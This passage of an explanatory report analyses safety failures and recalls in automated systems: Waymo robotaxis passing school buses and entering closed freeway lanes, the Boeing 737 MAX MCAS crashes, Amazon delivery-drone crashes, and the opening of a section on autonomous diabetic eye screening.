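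An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that met an oncoming school bus on a four-lane street in Austin. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

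The November update could not have prevented this, because it changed only what the software did once it recognised a bus with active signals. Here the car had stopped correctly, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. The car in Austin would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to withdraw its stop arms instead of relying on a remote check, which had looked like a sensible precaution after the Cruise crash.

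Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the update had improved performance to "a level better than human drivers". He gave no rates for either group, but he may well be right, because many drivers ignore school buses. Even so, a district that can fine or prosecute individual drivers has good reason to expect a company to correct a fault that all its cars share.

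### The school-hours restriction that Waymo declined

Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had solved the problem. NHTSA's head of defects investigation asked the company whether it would comply (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district's police chief, Waymo refused.

The request amounted to a temporary ODD restriction based on time. A school bus's stop zone moves with the bus and exists only while its lights are flashing, so it can't be marked on a map. Limiting the hours of service would have prevented most of these encounters without relying on the car's cameras. But Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours, and passengers would have gone back to human drivers, some of whom also pass stopped school buses. Waymo could have argued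 that the restriction wasn't worth these drawbacks. A narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops when buses use them, would have cut much less service.

### What the recall query can establish

On 6 November 2026, nearly a year after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked and what had caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's explanation that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

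That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the remedy failed, because the period after the update was much longer. Suppose a fleet commits 24 violations in the two months before a fix and 27 in the nine school months after it. Most of the violations come after the fix, but the monthly rate has fallen by 75%. If the fleet has also doubled its monthly mileage, the rate per mile has fallen even further.

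Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The lack of citations is encouraging because cameras on Austin's school buses had repeatedly caught Waymo's cars. But it does not show that violations have stopped, since the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. The first violation that Waymo attributed to the defect drew no citation. The reply also implies that citations continued until about March, roughly four months after the update.

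NHTSA's count and Waymo's reply could both be accurate. The November update may have fixed the conflict between the two rules but left other causes, such as wrong answers from remote assistants, which Waymo later reduced over the winter. If so, the recall fixed the defect described in the filing but did not stop the behaviour that worried the schools.

### Floodwater in Texas and Georgia

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross. It slowed down but still drove in. On faster roads, the software slowed the car for possible deep water but did not necessarily stop it.

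Waymo restricted the fleet the same day by changing its maps and weather controls so that cars would avoid faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The main advantage of an ODD restriction as an interim remedy is that a company can apply it to every car within hours, before its engineers know how to correct the software.

The restriction replaces a hard judgement about the water ahead with an easier one about where and when floods are likely, so it depends on the forecast and on a list of roads that flood. Rain can be heavier than predicted, a blocked drain can flood a street that has never flooded before, and water can remain after the rain has stopped. In a hypothetical city with 40 days of heavy-rain warnings a year, a given road might flood on four of those days and on one day without a warning. Closing the road to robotaxis during warnings would prevent four of the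 five encounters with floodwater, but would also stop service there on 36 days when the road doesn't flood. A stricter rule would prevent the fifth encounter only by closing the road on many more days.

In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta and in Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The April restriction had not kept the fleet out of floodwater, but it was aimed at faster roads, and some of these cars may have been on streets it did not cover. Pausing the whole service was a much cruder limit, but it did not require anyone to predict which streets would flood.

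When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and would have to describe one in an amended report.

### Closed lanes and the June recall

Waymo began freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its vehicles' entries into closed freeway lanes came in clusters.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries in Phoenix, where cars pass ramp closure signs and drive into planned work zones; Waymo then restricts freeway driving |
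| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the recall software; cars begin to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the ODD to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
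| 11 November | Waymo's interim remedy covers all 4,488 cars; California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |

Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée in May when, he said, the car sped up among construction signs and lights while police chased it. He told CBS San Francisco he had expected to die (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

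Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the cars entering closed freeway lanes, which could act separately or together: the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or it did not recognise the work zone. Waymo has not described the calculation, but a simplified planner shows how the two causes could combine. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 to driving in a closed lane and 40 to staying behind a vehicle that may brake suddenly, then chooses the option with the lower expected penalty. If it puts the chance that the next lane is closed at 100%, the car stays where it is. If it puts the chance at only 30%, the expected penalty for changing lanes is 30, and the car moves over. The planner may be especially likely to choose the closed lane because the cones have cleared it of traffic.

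Doubling the penalty for closed lanes to 200 would keep the car in place at 30%, but not at 15%. An absolute ban on crossing a line of cones would cause problems when a worker waves traffic through or a car needs the closed lane to avoid a crash. The cars therefore need both better recognition and better priorities, which Waymo's June update was meant to provide. The update also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in a work zone. Separately, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one.

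The school bus defect was similar, in that a rule that is reasonable by itself took precedence over another duty. The software prioritized not blocking a bus over staying stopped, just as it had prioritized keeping away from a hazard over staying out of a closed lane.

Accounts differ on when the cars returned to freeways. Waymo's amended filing gives 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The later date may be when passengers could take freeway trips again.

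### Why a map cannot hold a temporary boundary

Waymo can easily enforce a permanent limit with a map. If it excludes a freeway, the route planner never chooses that freeway, and the car does not have to recognise the limit on the road. But when a crew closes a lane at 10 p.m., the closure is not on the map. Either Waymo learns of it and marks it in time, or the car has to detect it on the road.

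The software has to recognise the cones both to stay out of closed lanes and to register that it has left its ODD if it enters one. A car that misses the cones may drive into a closed lane and will not begin a fallback, because its software still treats the road as an ordinary freeway.

An incident from April 2024 shows the contrast between the two kinds of limit. The only other route for a Waymo car returning to its San Francisco depot was the freeway, which the company then used in the Bay Area only with a human driver on board. The car stayed within that limit and pulled over in an area blocked off by cones. Five more Waymos and some human drivers followed it into the closed road, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo's staff needed about 30 minutes to clear the lanes.

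Suppose a fleet's cars would meet 1,000 lane closures a month, and the operator learns of 900 in advance and routes the cars around them. If the cars recognise 95% of the other 100, they enter five closed lanes a month. But unannounced closures are likely to be the hardest to recognise, because crews and police set them up in a hurry after a crash or a spill, perhaps with one patrol car and no cones. If the cars recognise only 80% of these, they enter 20. The operator's routing can also miss planned closures when a crew starts early or moves its cones during the night.

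The entries into closed lanes also cluster, because every Waymo car runs the same software. On 18 May, seven cars drove into closed lanes in one night. If seven human drivers passed a set of badly placed cones, one might take the wrong gap. The spring's 13 entries therefore amount to only a few independent failures, each involving several cars.

### The narrower limit of 6 November

The problem recurred in the autumn, after the June remedy, and again after a later, narrower ODD restriction. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight incidents in which its cars failed to respond properly to lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the November recall filings. On 6 November the company adjusted the ODD to make its cars less likely to enter closed lanes, but kept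 them on freeways. Three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone on 9 November. Waymo added further limits over the next two days and then took its cars off freeways altogether.

The restriction of 6 November failed within three days. Complete withdrawal relies on a boundary that is already on the map, while a narrower limit preserves more of the service but works only as well as the company or the car can locate each closure. In its filing, Waymo does not publicly explain how the three cars got past the new limit, so the error could lie in the closure information, the cars' recognition of cones, or both.

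California's DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, which its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, dated to 5 November (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's filing dates the last three incidents to 9 November. The simplest explanation is that these were separate events, and that the cars of 5 November are among the eight incidents up to 6 November. But both accounts involve three cars, and the DMV also said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction, so Groveman may have misdated the incidents of 9 November. Either way, the filing shows that cars entered closed lanes after Waymo had narrowed the ODD to prevent it.

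### Boundaries that move

On 6 November the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them so that a crew can clear debris. Unlike cones, the patrol cars marking the edge of the closed area move. A Waymo drove past the waiting traffic and tried to get round the patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder, until several officers blocked it with their vehicles (AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Freedom Bunker).

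A traffic break lasts only minutes and keeps moving along the road, so no closure notice could have reached the car in time. A human driver understands it from what everyone else on the road is doing. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break may contain no sign of construction.

Waymo's other November recall concerns another temporary boundary, an officer's hand signal. On 8 May 2026 an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. Once the junction looked empty, the car set off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the instruction but did not reliably retain it when the officer was out of view. Uber's software in Tempe had a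 related weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It says it has linked only one collision to the defect. Both November recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A company spokesperson described the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

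### No collisions, but an "imminent hazard"

The DMV's order of 11 November bars Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, whether for passengers or testing. The department acted under rules it adopted in April. It found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present, even after earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway service in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

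Waymo reported no collisions in any of the 11 autumn incidents. By the reasoning used for test mileage, 11 events without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to about 24% per event. Waymo's June filing mentions no collisions among the 13 spring entries either. Counting all 24 lowers the upper limit to about 12%, but the uncertainty is greater than this suggests because the cars entered in groups, at the same places and times. The record therefore cannot show that driving through a work zone at speed is safe. The workers may just have been in other parts of the closed lanes when the cars came through.

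Waymo's better argument, made in its school bus filing, is that the sensors and software that detect and avoid people keep working while a car breaks the rule. A robotaxi in a closed lane would probably brake for a worker it recognised. But it would be travelling at freeway speed through an area laid out on the assumption that no traffic will come. The work zone may contain open trenches, reversing trucks and people with their backs to the road. The software may also have failed to recognise the zone, which gives little reason to trust it to recognise the objects inside.

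Crash rates could easily fail to reflect these problems. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling in the same period. A fleet driving four million miles a week covers about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, and at Waymo's published rate it would have about 15 crashes with injuries. If one of the 11 incidents had injured someone, the total would have been 16, well within normal variation. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, so it would not include a crash in a freeway work zone.

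An average crash rate also does not show how unevenly the risk is shared. Passengers and other drivers benefit from a low overall rate, but the danger from this defect falls mainly on road crews and highway patrol officers. If the cars became much more dangerous for these workers and slightly safer for everyone else, the rate per million miles would hardly change.

Because of the order, some passengers will switch to human drivers and others will take longer routes on city streets. It is unclear how much this reduces safety, because Waymo has not published a comparison of its freeway driving with that of people. Human drivers also stray into work zones, but neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's includes a rate for them. Even so, the department had good grounds for its finding. Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes after the company installed a remedy in June and again after it installed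 a narrower limit on 6 November, and one more entry could kill several people. The order allows Waymo to keep driving on city streets and to test on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Entries into closed lanes are much easier to measure than deaths. To show with 95% confidence that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. Fifty test cars, each passing three closures a night, could reach that number in 20 nights. The closures would have to differ, because 50 cars passing the same cones with the same software are little more than one test. Traffic breaks are too rare for this method,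 so Waymo would probably have to stage them on a closed course with patrol cars.

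## Aircraft software that trusted a faulty sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX and Amazon's delivery drones

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes partly because their software misread the road. Software can also cause harm when it works as written but a sensor gives it a false measurement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed this way in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In December 2024, false sensor readings also led two Amazon delivery drones to shut off their motors more than 180 feet above a test range. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the airliner and, shortly before the drone crashes, had cleared the drone for commercial deliveries.

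### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added a software function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

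The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked when Boeing first delivered the aircraft:

1. It could act only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
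4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Normally, lowering the nose lowered the sensor's reading, so MCAS stopped. But if the sensor read far too high, the reading could stay above the threshold however low the nose went, and MCAS would start again each time the pilots corrected it.

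MCAS also became more powerful late in development. Boeing had designed it for fairly high speeds, at which a small movement of the stabiliser is enough, and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, about a year before certification, Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds, at which the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Because the limit applied to each activation separately, two activations that the pilots did not correct could move the stabiliser up to 5 degrees. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator after the change, and Boeing concluded that its severity had not changed.

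### How Boeing classified the hazard

To certify an airliner, a manufacturer does a hazard analysis of each function and classifies every failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The classification determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. By convention, a major failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion.

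Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as a major failure, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. A major failure may make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work, but should not destroy the aircraft.

This classification depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would readily notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls. They could then return to level flight with the control column or the trim switches. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise it as a runaway and follow the procedure, which includes disconnecting its electric motor with two cutout switches. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, and Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models.

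If a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and must not cause a crash more than once in a billion hours, pilots can mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times. By the rule used for test mileage, demonstrating that level of reliability would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a mistake. Thirty successful trials would only rule out an error rate above roughly 10%.

The FAA did not ask manufacturers for such a demonstration, and nobody had a good substitute. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry warned that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

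The classification also affected the choice of sensors. Under the FAA's fail-safe principles, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic classification would have ruled out a design that one false reading could trigger. The classification of major allowed Boeing to use one sensor at a time and, in effect, to rely on the pilots' assumed response instead of a second sensor.

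### What the simulator tests left out

For the simulator tests, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly, as fast and for as long as an MCAS command would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing explained that it wanted to test how the pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. It therefore did not simulate the failures that could set off MCAS, such as a false angle-of-attack reading.

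On the real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading affected much more than MCAS.

| What the pilots would notice | In Boeing's simulator tests | In flight with a false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Turning trim wheel, dropping nose and heavier column | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

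The extra warnings distracted the crew and complicated their response. Pilots lower the nose in response to an impending stall, but they have to raise it when the stabiliser is forcing it down. The airspeed and altitude alerts also have their own checklists, which compete for the crew's attention with the runaway stabiliser procedure.

Boeing's approach was practical because many faults can move a stabiliser, and one test of the movement could cover them all if they had no other effects that changed how pilots responded. However, Boeing did not examine the combined alerts in its written safety analysis or its simulator tests. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered their effect on pilots.

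In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents it gave the FAA.

### Three flights with false readings

The fault occurred on three known flights, including one that landed safely.

| | Lion Air, flight before the accident | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
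|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | 59° higher |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew's response | Trimmed the nose up several times, then used the cutout switches | Trimmed against more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not fully against the last few | Trimmed twice, then apparently used the cutout switches and later reversed them |
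| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 people on board died | All 157 people on board died |

The first flight is the best evidence for Boeing's assumptions, because the crew worked out that the stabiliser was moving on its own and disconnected its motor, though only after several activations. The captain then switched the motor back on and disconnected it again when the problem returned. The crew went through three checklists and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the NTSB's account, the captain told an engineer after landing about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the account does not mention him reporting the stabiliser. The same aircraft took off as flight 610 with the same sensor error.

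On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading. It instructed pilots to switch the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. This interim remedy still relied on pilots to identify the problem quickly among several alerts.

The Ethiopian Airlines crash four months later showed a further difficulty with the cutout switches, because they disconnect the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS. The captain began to trim the nose up about 12 seconds after MCAS first acted, but only partly undid its effect. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the switches and apparently used them. Without electric trim, they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered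 two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that somebody had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### How investigators weighed design, crew and maintenance

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the report's nine contributing factors and describes Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required the other factors. An Associated Press story in the Samoa Observer, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, emphasises that MCAS depended on a single sensor and that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if it malfunctioned. An AFP report in The Phnom Penh Post also cites poor performance by the flight crew.

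The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators found the sensor was miscalibrated when it left the repair firm Xtra, and that the airline's mechanic did not detect this when checking it after installation. Xtra disputed the findings of a separate FAA enforcement case and said the case did not indicate it was responsible for the accident.

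Boeing (2019) commended the Indonesian investigators and, in the part of its statement quoted by Flightradar24, promised changes to prevent the same flight control conditions "from ever happening again". Boeing maintained that it had followed FAA guidance during certification. The NTSB largely accepted this, so it wanted the FAA to have other airliners' safety assessments checked for the same weakness. But the guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that crews would respond correctly partly on the basis that the manufacturers had designed the warnings to minimise crew errors, and Boeing had not tested the warnings that a false reading would produce.

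The NTSB said its report did not analyse what the accident pilots did, so the report neither blames nor clears them. Better maintenance could have prevented the Lion Air crash, and a crew that quickly used the cutout switches might have survived it. But the second crash involved a different airline, crew and aircraft, and a much larger sensor error. Both crashes involved the same MCAS design, which left little margin for the ordinary mistakes that mechanics and pilots make.

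### The redesign and the value of a second sensor

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column. The FAA also required new pilot training.

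Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. The revised MCAS therefore switches itself off when they disagree, which is a fail-safe response because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A fail-operational function, which must keep working after a fault, generally needs a third source so that two matching readings can outvote a faulty one.

Comparing the sensors offers little protection against a common-cause failure. If one workshop miscalibrated both sensors by the same amount, their readings would match and MCAS would use the wrong value.

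The software could also have checked whether a reading was physically plausible. The left sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines flight registered 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, far beyond any angle at which an airliner climbs, so a simple limit would have detected the error. Such a limit might have missed the 20-degree error on the Lion Air aircraft, but comparing the two sensors would have revealed it.

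The NTSB also made recommendations beyond MCAS, asking the FAA to develop tested methods for validating assumptions about pilots and to require cockpit systems that show which action is most urgent when several alerts sound together. It noted that French investigators had described a similar problem in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked speed sensors.

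### The drones that shut down in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically on six propellers and cruises like an aeroplane. It weighs about 78 pounds, carries packages of up to five pounds and flies at up to 400 feet, according to an environmental document from the FAA. It has no pilot to correct a false sensor reading, so its software needs some other protection.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes two crashes on 16 December 2024 at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. One MK30 drone had delivered a package to a dummy house and returned to its landing pad when it cut power to its propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 217 feet hits the ground after 3.7 seconds at about 80 mph.

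The drones estimated their height with lidar. Bloomberg, which had reviewed NTSB documents, reported that false lidar readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed, so it stopped the propellers as designed. The NTSB gave the probable cause of one of the crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

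Accounts differ on whether rain contributed. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in such conditions. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause mentions only the software update, so the role of rain is less certain. Even if rain did disturb the lidar, the more serious weakness was that a false height reading could stop the motors in flight.

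### The missing contact switches

Three people familiar with Amazon's previous model, the MK27, told Bloomberg that it also had squat switches to detect a landing. These were two metal prongs that stuck out underneath and were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of them said the software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, indicated one.

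Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers, because both switches would have indicated that the drone was still in the air. If mud had jammed both switches, they could have outvoted a working lidar. But rain, dust or a lidar software update would be unlikely to affect the lidar and a mechanical switch at the same time.

It is unclear why Amazon removed the switches. Bloomberg suggested cost and weight, and one of its sources pointed out that the MK27 could land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet.

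Amazon called the story misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. It said it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors and that regulators had validated the design. The FAA document also describes the drone's camera and avionics as having "redundancy for critical systems". Amazon is right that a different design might have failed in other ways, but its reply is weaker on the Oregon failure, because whatever replaced the switches did not prevent a false height reading from shutting down two drones within four minutes.

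Amazon paused its delivery service in January 2025 but said the crashes were not the "primary reason". It had found that dust around its Phoenix base could, in rare cases, cause inaccurate altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so that one faulty lidar reading can't cause an accident. It declined to describe how they work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new inputs are independent of one another.

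### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on delivery flights struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. The times below come from the NTSB's factual records, which the independent website NTSB Reports reproduces in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

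| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | A mobile crane arrives at a site 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
| 6:58 a.m. | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 a.m. | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 a.m. | The first drone leaves on a route about 200 feet above the ground |
| 9:49 a.m. | It hits the crane, whose tip is about 197 feet high |
| 9:56 a.m. | The second drone leaves |
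| 9:58 a.m. | It hits the same crane |
| About midday | Ground crew's next scan is due |

Amazon relied on two scans a day to find obstacles along its routes. That works for buildings and masts, but a crane can go up in half an hour. The crane in this case stood beside the route for nearly two hours before the first collision. If workers had raised it just after the midday scan, Amazon's ground crew might not have noticed it until the next morning. Waymo's maps of freeway closures had the same weakness.

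The second collision was easier to prevent. The second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first drone's flight data ended. A rule that stopped all departures on a route after an unexplained loss would have kept the second drone on the ground, even if nobody knew about the crane.

Amazon said it was confident "that there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. The company added more thorough visual inspections for moving obstructions and resumed flights two days after the crash. If the drones worked as designed, as they may well have, then the design did not reliably detect a large crane in clear daylight with ten miles of visibility, and depended on people to find it first. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private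 pilots, argued that two collisions with one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The NTSB's factual records include no probable cause.

MK30s have since hit cables and buildings. In November 2025 one clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing after a delivery, and then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone looks for a clear place to come down. Another crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, according to FLYING. On 20 November 2026 a drone in Huntington Woods, Michigan, rose into a fibre-optic cable after a delivery, lost a propeller, struck a garage and got tangled in power lines (Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026)). The FAA is investigating.

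Amazon calls such incidents "extremely rare" in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Crashes can be rare per flight and still happen regularly, because at nearly 6,000 flights a day, a one-in-a-million event would occur about every five and a half months. The Waco and Michigan drones both struck a cable while climbing, a year apart, so cables above the delivery point deserve specific tests.

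### Which tests would have exposed the faults

Boeing could have found the problem by feeding a false angle-of-attack reading into its simulator from take-off and letting every connected system respond. The pilots would have faced the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts together with the repeated nose-down movements. Boeing did not run this test because it had defined the hazard as an unintended movement of the stabiliser, whatever the cause, and FAA guidance gave no clear direction to consider several alerts at once. Boeing had another opportunity to find the problem in 2016, when it reassessed MCAS after making it more powerful.

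For the MK30, the equivalent test would feed the software a lidar reading of zero height while a simulated drone hovers at 200 feet. This test needs no aircraft and takes minutes. Amazon has not said whether it ran such a test before the December flights. Amazon does test the drone's responses to other emergencies. In February 2025, for example, staff at Pendleton put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 to test its contingent landing, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Those tests examine how the drone responds to real obstacles, not to a false measurement.

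Amazon discovered the fault in its drones during flight tests over a closed range, an important advantage over Boeing, whose 737 MAX fault came to light on passenger flights. In both cases, as in the Washington Metro collision, the designers had not adequately protected the system against a false signal that looked valid.

To prepare for a hazard like the crane, Amazon needed to test its procedures rather than the drone's altitude software. Staff could have raised an obstacle on a practice route just after the morning scan and checked whether anyone or the drone noticed it. Amazon did not do this, probably because it treated a route as clear until the next scan.

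Engineers can systematically test how software handles false readings when only one sensor fails at a time. If an aircraft had 20 sensors, and each could freeze, read too high, read too low or drop out, testing every failure in ten phases of flight would take 800 runs. A computer could finish these in about 13 hours at one minute each. Testing every pair of failures would take 30,400 runs, or about three weeks. Tests with human pilots are much slower, so engineers have to choose a few failures, normally starting with those the hazard analysis rates as most severe. Boeing's analysis had rated unintended MCAS operation as only major, on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly, but that assumption itself needed testing.

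## Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease, from trial to clinic

Software that screens photographs of the eye can harm patients by missing disease that then goes untreated. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices symptoms, yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic system in any field of medicine to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image.

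### From photograph to referral

IDx-DR works in a fixed order:

1. A member of the clinic's staff takes four photographs, two of each eye.
2. The software checks that they show the right part of the retina and are sharp and properly exposed.
3. If they fail, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and can try three more times.
4. Once the photographs pass, separate detectors look for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another program combines their outputs.
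5. The system reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not, in which case the patient returns for routine screening. If no attempt produces usable photographs, it reports "insufficient quality".

### The trial behind the authorisation

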